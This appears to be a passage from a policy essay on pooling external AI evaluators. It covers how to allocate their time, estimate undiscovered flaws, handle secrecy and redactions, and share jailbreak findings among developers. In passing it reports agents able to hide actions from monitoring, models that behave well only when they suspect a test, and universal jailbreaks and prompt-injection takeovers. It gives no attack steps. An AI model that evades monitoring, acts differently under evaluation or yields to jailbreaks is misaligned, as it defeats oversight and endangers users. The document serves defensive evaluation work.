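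Incidents are harder to plan for. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had less than four expert-weeks on site, which wasn't enough. If the pool in the example set aside eight of its 40 weeks for incidents, and the two models were equally dangerous, each developer would get 16 weeks instead of 20, and the chance of finding the flaw in its model would fall from 88% to 81%. That is a substantial drop, but evaluators can use the reserved weeks to train beginners or improve tests, and stop when an incident happens.

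*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the investigators at OpenAI couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. More staff would not have solved these problems, so members should agree in advance what access investigators will have after an incident. Kalkar and colleagues propose releasing reserve money only when documented evidence or risk justifies it, and the pool could apply the same rule to reserved weeks of expert time.

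When requests clash, incidents that are still causing harm should come first, then retests of serious flaws in models about to launch, then new models in order of danger, and then the rest in order of booking. Only an incident should interrupt a test already under way, because evaluators lose time whenever they switch. Members will be tempted to call every delay an emergency, so the administrator should check each claim and, if it was exaggerated, deduct the time from that member's next allocation.

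A government may override this booking order. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their September models with Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. If a pool has evaluators in several countries, some of them could have to wait, however early the member booked.

If demand still exceeds supply, the administrator can look outside the pool. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest academics with the right skills.

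### Deciding when to stop

So far we have assumed that each model has one flaw. In practice nobody knows how many flaws a model has, but two teams that search it independently can estimate the number.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the small developer's model, the other finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 flaws are about 30% of the total:

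(20 × 15)/6 = 50

Together the teams have found 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain unfound.

If each expert-week has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, the next week should find about two of the 21. After 22 weeks in total, about five of the original 50 would remain, and another week would find a new one only about half the time. The pool might reasonably stop there, unless even one missed flaw could be catastrophic.

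The same estimate can help the administrator move time between members. Suppose two teams find 12 and 10 flaws in the large developer's model, with eight in common. The estimated total is 15, of which they have already found 14. In another week they would find about 0.1 more flaws, so that week should go to the small developer even if the large developer's flaws are ten times as harmful. The administrator could leave the last eight or ten weeks of testing unassigned until these estimates are available.

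With only six shared flaws, the estimate can be badly wrong. The true total could be anywhere from the low thirties to more than 100, even if the teams are equally likely to find every flaw. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, and both teams should count only flaws above an agreed level of severity.

Teams that think alike make the estimate too low. Suppose the model really has 50 flaws, but both teams learned red-teaming in the same place and try the same attacks first. They again find 20 and 15, but now ten are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 30, and the teams have found 25 different flaws, so only five seem to remain when there are really 25. The same happens if some flaws are easier to find than others, which is probably true of most models. The administrator should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum.

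The opposite error occurs if the teams divide the work. If one tests biology and the other hacking, they will find few of the same flaws, and the formula will give far too high a total. For the estimate to work, both teams must search the whole model without sharing what they find. That duplicates some effort, so the pool may want to do it only for the most dangerous models.

Both teams may miss a flaw, however many weeks they spend, if the model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. The estimate would then leave that flaw out. Chan told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them.

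## Access, secrecy and publication when evaluators serve rivals

Apollo Research argues that evaluators need to see more than a model's answers, because a model may behave well only when its situation looks like a test. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will check whether training gave models an incentive to subvert the company's controls, which requires access to training data and records of how OpenAI intervened during training. The same material would be very useful to a competitor, and an evaluator from a shared pool may work for that competitor next.

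### What each side needs to protect

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. An evaluator could do this without copying any files. Suppose she spends four months at one developer and learns that an expensive training method failed there. If the next developer mentions that it is about to try the same method, her expression alone could reveal the failure and save that developer months of work.

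A simple ban on sharing trade secrets with evaluators would exclude much of the evidence they need. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Secrecy can protect the public too. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, malicious actors could use some of its safety information, and other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. During their summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA. Publishing full instructions for exploiting the flaw before OpenAI fixed it would have been dangerous.

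An evaluator that holds five developers' secrets is also a more attractive target for thieves than one that holds a single developer's. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

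Evaluators also need to keep some test questions private so that their tests stay valid, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The pool's rules therefore have to protect evaluators' secrets from developers as well as developers' secrets from evaluators.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

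In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

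Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

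According to Reuters, Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Anthropic can't veto publication by METR, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

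OpenAI's publication terms for evaluators changed between the summer and November. The July pilot produced a 61-page internal report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo says, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, that under the November agreement it will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

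| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One person each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary, with redactions they couldn't disclose |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow reviews | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic's second tier | | More information | No approval; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
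| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | For the first, model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
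| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic compared its system to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. However, METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't remove its examiners.

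The first tier is also a kind of probation. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. In a pool with five members, a newcomer might have to go through probation five times. If the administrator checked newcomers' work instead, using planted flaws and back-checks, members would have less reason to insist on their own probation.

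### Whether OpenAI kept its September promise

Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the company's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

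Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual evaluators. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

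OpenAI says it is giving evaluators deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims, that they can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Narrow access may be enough for a narrow question. For example, Transluce can probably review a set of tests without reading everyone's messages. But employees who aren't on an approved list may know about problems that nobody thought to include in the assignment, and an evaluator who can't speak to them freely will have trouble finding out.

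Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI won't confirm her account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

The November terms therefore fall short of employee-like access, even though they let Apollo disclose more than METR and Redwood could after the summer pilot. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

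OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, partly in connection with an outside organisation that evaluates models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, but the Wall Street Journal did not link the dismissals to that work, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes.

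Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, saying that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter (quoted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Early reports didn't identify the information involved or the organisation that received it, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right.

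The dispute could still make evaluators' work harder. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know what she may tell evaluators will probably say very little. A pool's contracts should list the subjects employees can discuss, let evaluators interview them without a manager present, and bar members from punishing employees who keep to the list.

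### What exclusivity would do to eight evaluators

One measure discussed in the October talks would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters' description does not specify whether this would apply to individuals or to whole organisations, a distinction that matters a great deal for a small pool.

Suppose a pool has eight evaluators: two biologists, three security specialists and three alignment specialists. Each group comes from a different organisation. Three developers plan to launch models at the end of the same 16-week period. Each developer needs eight expert-weeks of biology testing, 12 of security and 12 of alignment. Together they need 96 expert-weeks, and the evaluators can provide 128.

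| Rule | Needed work completed | Effect on the developers |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusivity | 96 expert-weeks | Everyone gets all the tests |
| Each person works at one developer at a time but can move after finishing | 96 | One developer waits until week nine for a biologist |
| The same, with an eight-week cooling-off period between developers | 88 | One developer gets no biology tests, or two get incomplete ones |
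| Each person stays with one developer for all 16 weeks | 88 | One developer gets no biology tests |
| Each organisation works with one developer for all 16 weeks | 32 | Each developer gets tests in only one subject |

A ban on simultaneous work reduces testing only slightly if it applies to individuals and their visits are short. But if each person has to stay for 16 weeks, the two biologists can serve only two developers. The third developer then gets no biology tests, even though the pool loses only eight of the 96 expert-weeks.

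Having the two biologists spend their spare time testing their own hosts' models more thoroughly wouldn't make up for the loss. Suppose, as before, that each expert-week has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. With 16 weeks each, the two hosts would each have an 81% chance of finding a biology flaw, and the third developer would have no chance. If all three shared the 32 weeks equally, each would have about a 67% chance.

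The last rule in the table would remove most of the pool's value. It would also let a developer deprive its rivals of every biologist in the pool by embedding just one. An organisation that can work for only one developer depends completely on that developer and has no others to compare it with.

Anthropic and OpenAI evidently didn't impose such a rule on METR, which has agreements with both. If they had, METR would have had to choose between them, and it couldn't have produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models. Exclusivity for individuals would have mattered much less, because METR's three-week visits to Anthropic and OpenAI were months apart and the same person could have made both.

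Apollo Research makes a broader case for letting evaluators serve several developers. It argues that studying scheming takes different skills from building models, and that these skills give a developer little commercial advantage. One organisation can therefore gather the experts and spread their work across the industry, but only if such assessments become normal and don't depend on a single cooperative developer.

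### Keeping secrets as evaluators move

The pool should begin with separate teams for each developer, because these cost relatively little if people can change teams between assignments. METR already separates its sensitive projects, using six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", for each unreleased model (METR, 2026). Only the people evaluating a model can see its answers, and they work on a private copy of METR's code. New staff practise answering awkward questions about confidential work. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a model can help a listener work out which models it does have access to.

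After the spring exercise at Anthropic, METR gave the company a 26-page report but showed only some of its own staff a redacted version, according to METR (2026). Colleagues can't learn much from work they aren't allowed to read, so two teams might each waste a week on the same broken test. METR reduces this problem by sharing its general methods and tasks more widely inside the organisation, and a pool could do the same. A pool that restricted access this way would also lose some of the benefit of a shared queue, because an evaluator who is free for a day can't help a team whose material she isn't allowed to see.

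For the most sensitive material, evaluators should use devices that stay on the developer's premises. METR and Redwood did this at OpenAI, where OpenAI staff also accompanied them. This makes it harder to copy files or lose a laptop in transit, but evaluators can still remember what they read. If travel to the site takes half a day of every five-day week, the eight evaluators lose about 13 of their 128 expert-weeks. People who live far away may not be able to take part at all.

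If evaluators run their private tests on a developer's computer, the developer may also be able to read them. Evaluators could run the most valuable questions only on a neutral computer that both sides have inspected. Some reviews don't require evaluators to work at the developer's offices. METR (2025), for example, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

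Cooling-off periods deal with what evaluators remember, but they are expensive. If a visit lasts *v* weeks and the evaluator must then wait *c* weeks before working at a rival, the largest share of her time she can spend inside developers is:

*v*/(*v* + *c*)

If evaluators must wait four weeks before moving to a different developer, eight of them do the work of about five when visits last eight weeks, and of between three and four when visits last three weeks. Longer visits waste less time, but evaluators who stay too long may become friendly with their hosts. They also have a reason to stay, because they can return to the same developer without waiting.

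A pool should impose a cooling-off period only on evaluators who see sensitive material, which the developer should have to identify before the visit. A biologist who has only questioned a finished model probably knows little that would help a rival, whereas someone who has read the training code may know a great deal. Eight weeks, roughly the time between a leading developer's releases, might be a reasonable maximum for secrets that go out of date quickly. While they wait, evaluators can teach beginners or improve the pool's tests. The developer that asks for the wait should pay for it, which would discourage it from calling everything sensitive.

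### Publishing without giving secrets away

Contracts should define narrow categories of information that a developer can redact. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers almost everything an evaluator sees, the developer could block almost anything the evaluator wants to publish.

A pool could limit redactions to customers' data, legal advice, details of model architecture and training, and instructions that would help someone attack a system or make a weapon. Each redaction should have an expiry date where possible. For example, the description of a security flaw could become public 30 days after someone confirms the fix. Confirmation matters because OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this when they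 published.

Apollo's agreement usefully bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may have to take the conclusion on trust.

With narrow categories, evaluators spend some time negotiating redactions. In the example, three developers need tests in three subjects, which could produce nine reports. If discussing redactions takes two days per report, that adds up to 18 days, or almost four expert-weeks. Redactions may also remove details that would help other members fix the same flaw, so the pool will need a separate, confidential way to pass them on.

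Evaluators should always have the right to say what kind of information a developer withheld and how much it matters. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), METR and Redwood wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers learn much more from such a statement than from a redaction alone. A pool could require evaluators to list the category of each redaction in their reports and state whether it affects the conclusions. An evaluator that hasn't judged whether the secrecy was justified should say so, as METR (2026) did in its review of an Anthropic report that relied on non-public evidence.

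Exercising this right takes almost no expert time, but it may reduce access. A developer that expects an embarrassing list of redactions could refuse to show the evaluator the material. Reports should therefore list refused requests as well as redacted passages. Some statements also need careful wording, because "OpenAI removed a paragraph about a new training method" would reveal that the method exists.

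A list of redactions can't show what evaluators chose to leave out. METR and Redwood said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, but removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that in drafting and redacting it, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The pool's rules on assigning and rejecting evaluators can reduce the pressure to protect that access.

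Disagreements about redactions should go to an arbitrator who can read the whole report. The charter's three-day timetable for disputes about access would work here too. The developer would have to show that the passage falls into an agreed category, and the evaluator could argue that a shorter version would protect the secret. Meanwhile, the evaluator should publish everything not in dispute. Otherwise a developer could delay the entire report until after its launch by objecting to one paragraph.

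Arbitration adds another person who knows the developers' secrets, and few people will both understand the material and have no ties to any member. It also takes evaluators' time. If three of the nine reports lead to disputes and each dispute takes an evaluator two days, the pool loses a little over one expert-week, plus the arbitrator's fee. The pool should charge the fee to whichever side loses, up to a limit that a small evaluator can afford. During a dispute, the developer shouldn't be able to cut off the evaluator's access or cancel the rest of the assignment.

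## Passing a finding to every developer it affects

Some findings are worth passing on privately even when evaluators can't publish them in full. Developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse dangerous requests, so an attack that works on one model may work on others. Sharing what evaluators find in one developer's model can protect another developer's customers.

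### How far flaws carry over

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results.

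| Model | Universal jailbreaks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert-guided attacks produced 385 of the jailbreaks on Grok and 231 of those on Gemini. If FAR.AI used the same 500 attacks on both models, at least 116 must have worked on both (385 + 231 − 500), or half of those that broke Gemini. None broke the other two models. A flaw in one member's model may not affect the rest, so a pool should test each model before deciding whom to warn.

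FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI before release, so it has a tie to one of the two developers that did best. And a score of zero doesn't make a model unbreakable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.)

Other tests also found that models share the weakness to different degrees. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all were less safe under attack than in normal use. The security company Gray Swan measured how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it was reading. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against the best model and 94.3% against the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

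Attackers can switch to whichever model is easiest to break, so deliberate misuse resembles Hirshleifer's sea wall more closely than accidents do. If three developers fix a flaw but a fourth developer's equally capable model still has it, a determined attacker has lost very little.

### Why the second developer may never hear of it

Confidentiality agreements are one obstacle to sharing findings. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders who find certain jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in the companies' programmes for biological, chemical and nuclear risks must sign broad non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. If a jailbreak works on both companies' models, it is unclear whether someone who has reported it to one may tell the other. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help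 with hacking requires no such agreement and explicitly lets researchers inform other developers.

Other developers may have nobody to receive a report. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

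Researchers who do find the right channels have to repeat the work for each one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with between seven and 53 fields. Eight of the 12 had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients rarely passed reports on. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

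Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that fear of lawsuits, already a possible obstacle to mutual testing, may also discourage developers from acknowledging reports. A pool's charter should therefore require every member to name a person to receive findings, and to acknowledge each finding within a working day.

Finally, developers disagree about which flaws are serious. They usually grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a low grade makes their safeguards look better. Published scales also measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives up to ten points, based on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and the fidelity of the answers. The jailbreak in its worked example scores 6.95, but it would score zero on the draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 if it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from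 existing tools.

### What a flaw report contains

A 2025 paper with 34 authors, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list its main contents:

- the system and the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policy that the flaw violates
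- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first
- for harmful answers, how often they occur in response to relevant prompts

Without the frequency, a developer that tries an attack once and sees it fail might dismiss the report.

The paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone who can help fix a flaw. Besides the developer, that could include training data suppliers, websites that host the model, companies that build apps on it, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where the researcher Nicholas Carlini said it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw affects both a model's developer and the companies that use its API.

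FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. The user fills in one form with six required fields and chooses who should get the report. At launch, the tool could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It can also send them to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's experts review a report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

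A pool can use the same format but should add fields for who may see the report and whether recipients may know which member's model the evaluator was testing.

### The Forum's agreement and its older relatives

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a channel between developers. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that lets them share weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into their systems, and signs of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons. Recipients can use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

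Even before the agreement, the Forum warned researchers at other member companies when Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members have since shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the channel to develop test data for biology and hacking requests that could serve good or bad purposes, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

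The Forum says this led to concrete improvements, but its updates don't include the number of flaws members shared or fixed. The best-documented use has an obvious commercial motive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. American officials reportedly estimate that the copying costs the developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

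Computer security has two older arrangements. Companies in one industry, such as banking, warn each other about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), while CERT/CC coordinates the repair of flaws in products.

| | ISAC | CERT/CC | Forum's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies in one industry | Anyone can report; CERT/CC contacts the affected companies | Six AI developers |
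| What they share | Mainly attacks and how to stop them | Flaws in products | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Who learns of it | Mainly members | The public, once there is a repair | Members |

An AI developer that shares a jailbreak reveals a flaw in its own product to competitors, whereas a bank that warns others about a flaw in its email software is usually revealing a supplier's mistake. Members of the Forum can therefore copy an ISAC fairly easily when they share information about attackers, but they have more reason to withhold information about flaws. CERT/CC is the better model for sharing flaws, because an outsider decides who needs to know and when to tell the public.

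Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A pool could send its findings through the Forum if all its members belong to it. The pool would still need its own evaluators to test the other members' models and check the repairs, because the published terms of the agreement don't provide for either.

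### From finding to general lesson

A pool could handle a finding in seven steps:

1. The evaluator records the flaw in the standard format, and a colleague reproduces it.
2. Two evaluators grade it separately on a common scale and settle any difference.
3. The administrator sends the full report to the developer whose model they tested.
4. Evaluators try the same attack on the other members' models.
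5. The administrator gives the affected members the details under an embargo, which requires them to keep the flaw secret until a fixed date.
6. Evaluators test each repair with the original attack and some variations.
7. The pool publishes a general lesson that doesn't explain how to carry out the attack.

Members must agree to steps four and five when they join. If the administrator had to ask permission each time, the first developer could refuse and keep its rivals from learning about the flaw.

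Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a central body that would notify every affected developer at once. Under the seven steps, the first developer learns of the finding a few days before the rest, but the pool avoids sharing an attack with companies whose models resist it.

For step two, the pool may soon have a scale that several developers accept. In November 2026 the Forum published a draft that gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Both this draft and Anthropic's cover only hacking, so the pool will need another scale for biology.

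Both drafts also compare a jailbroken model with what attackers can already get elsewhere, including from other models. Suppose four members' models have the same flaw. Each member could claim that its flaw gives attackers nothing new, since they could use one of the other three models. The pool should therefore grade the flaw as if every other affected member had already fixed it. If the attack leaks, the pool should also raise the grade and shorten the embargo, because anyone can then find the attack.

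### One flaw and four developers

Suppose a pool has four members, A, B, C and D. The first three have large safety teams, but D has one safety engineer, who is busy with a launch. An evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets A's model to write working malware.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The evaluator records the flaw, and a colleague reproduces it. |
| 2 March | Both grade it as high. A gets the full report. |
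| 3–5 March | An evaluator tries the attack 100 times on each of the other models. It works 40 times on B's, never on C's and 85 times on D's. |
| 5 March | B and D get the details under an embargo until 16 April. C gets a general description and its own result. |
| 8 March | D switches off the feature that the attack depends on. An evaluator arrives to help its engineer for two weeks. |
| 19 March | A's and B's repairs pass their tests. |
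| 9 April | An evaluator from another organisation tests D's repair, and the attack still works 12 times in 100. |
| 12 April | The administrator extends the embargo to 30 April, provided that D leaves the feature off. The evaluator returns for three days. |
| 21 April | D's second repair passes. |
| 23 April | The pool publishes the lesson that developers should test their safeguards in long conversations as well as with single questions. |

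If the pool had told only A, an attacker could have moved to B's or D's model in March. D would probably have left the flaw in place if the pool had sent it only a report, because its engineer had no time to use the advice.

The work takes about 22 days of evaluators' time, or 4.4 expert-weeks: two days to reproduce and grade the flaw, three to test the other models, 13 to help D and four to test repairs. If each expert-week has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw, as in the earlier examples, B and D would each need ten expert-weeks on average to find it separately. More than half the time goes to D, but D's model was also the easiest to attack.

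C shouldn't conclude that it is safe. When an attack fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate someone who tried it 50 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. For a critical flaw, the pool could run 1,000 attempts. If all of them failed, the highest plausible success rate would fall to about 0.3%. The same caution applies to repairs, especially for agents. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, notes that agents' failures often have no patch, because the problem is behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next.

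The administrator should grant only one extension, or D could keep the lesson from everyone else indefinitely. If D's second repair had failed, the pool should still have published the lesson on 30 April, without naming D, and warned the companies that build on D's model.

D also needs protection from too many reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The administrator should merge duplicates and send D the most serious flaws first.

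### Spreading dangerous knowledge

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company given the details has a 2% chance of leaking them during the embargo. Telling B and D as well as A raises the chance of a leak from 2% to about 6%, and telling C too would raise it to about 8%. That added risk is a good reason to leave out C, but not B or D, whose customers are already at risk.

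Secrecy matters more when a flaw is harder to find. When a jailbreak costs $58 to find, attackers will probably discover one without a leak, so the pool should accept some risk of a leak to get the flaw fixed quickly. An attack that took specialists months to develop deserves more caution, so the administrator could have evaluators run the test at each affected developer's office instead of sending instructions.

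The pool rarely needs to pass on the harmful answers. To fix a flaw that lets a model reveal how to make a weapon, a developer needs the attack, the subject, and an expert's confirmation that the answers were dangerous, but not the instructions the model gave.

### Developers that keep their problems to themselves

The Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear lawsuits, regulatory penalties or giving competitors an advantage. A developer that expects other developers to hear about every flaw may book fewer tests or steer evaluators away from its weakest areas.

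Some loss is acceptable. If each finding affects *k* other members on average, sharing leads to more repairs than secrecy as long as the number of findings falls by less than:

*k*/(*k* + 1)

Suppose evaluators would find 20 flaws if they reported only to the developer concerned, and each would lead to one repair. If each flaw also affects two other members, sharing produces more repairs even if the number of findings falls to seven. But if half of the findings affect one other member and the rest affect none, sharing produces fewer repairs once the number of findings falls by more than a third. Since carry-over is uneven, a pool should measure *k* in its first year instead of assuming it is high.

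The pool can also reduce the harm that sharing does to the developer whose model was tested. Notices shouldn't name that developer, though in a pool of four the others may guess which one it is. Members should promise not to mention one another's flaws in advertising or sales meetings, and to use what they learn only for safety, as the Forum's members do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving other developers information about risks and how to reduce them, but sharing details of how a developer built its model only with governments. Requiring a minimum amount of testing also helps, because a developer then can't avoid findings by booking no tests.

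The Forum also advises that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report. That is reasonable for a flaw nobody has exploited. But if someone has already used the flaw to cause harm, the pool's confidentiality rules shouldn't delay a report to the authorities.

### Whether to tell non-members

Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. This gives developers a reason to join and stops outsiders from free-riding on members' work. But withholding information about a serious flaw from an outsider would endanger its users, as it would with a suspended member. Attackers could also turn to the outsider's models once members had fixed theirs.

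Such a rule could miss xAI, which doesn't belong to the Forum and whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four models to break in FAR.AI's tests. Membership doesn't guarantee that a developer's models will resist attack, since Google belongs and its Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly. Publicly documented techniques broke both models, so their developers probably needed the will or the staff to fix the flaws more than they needed information.

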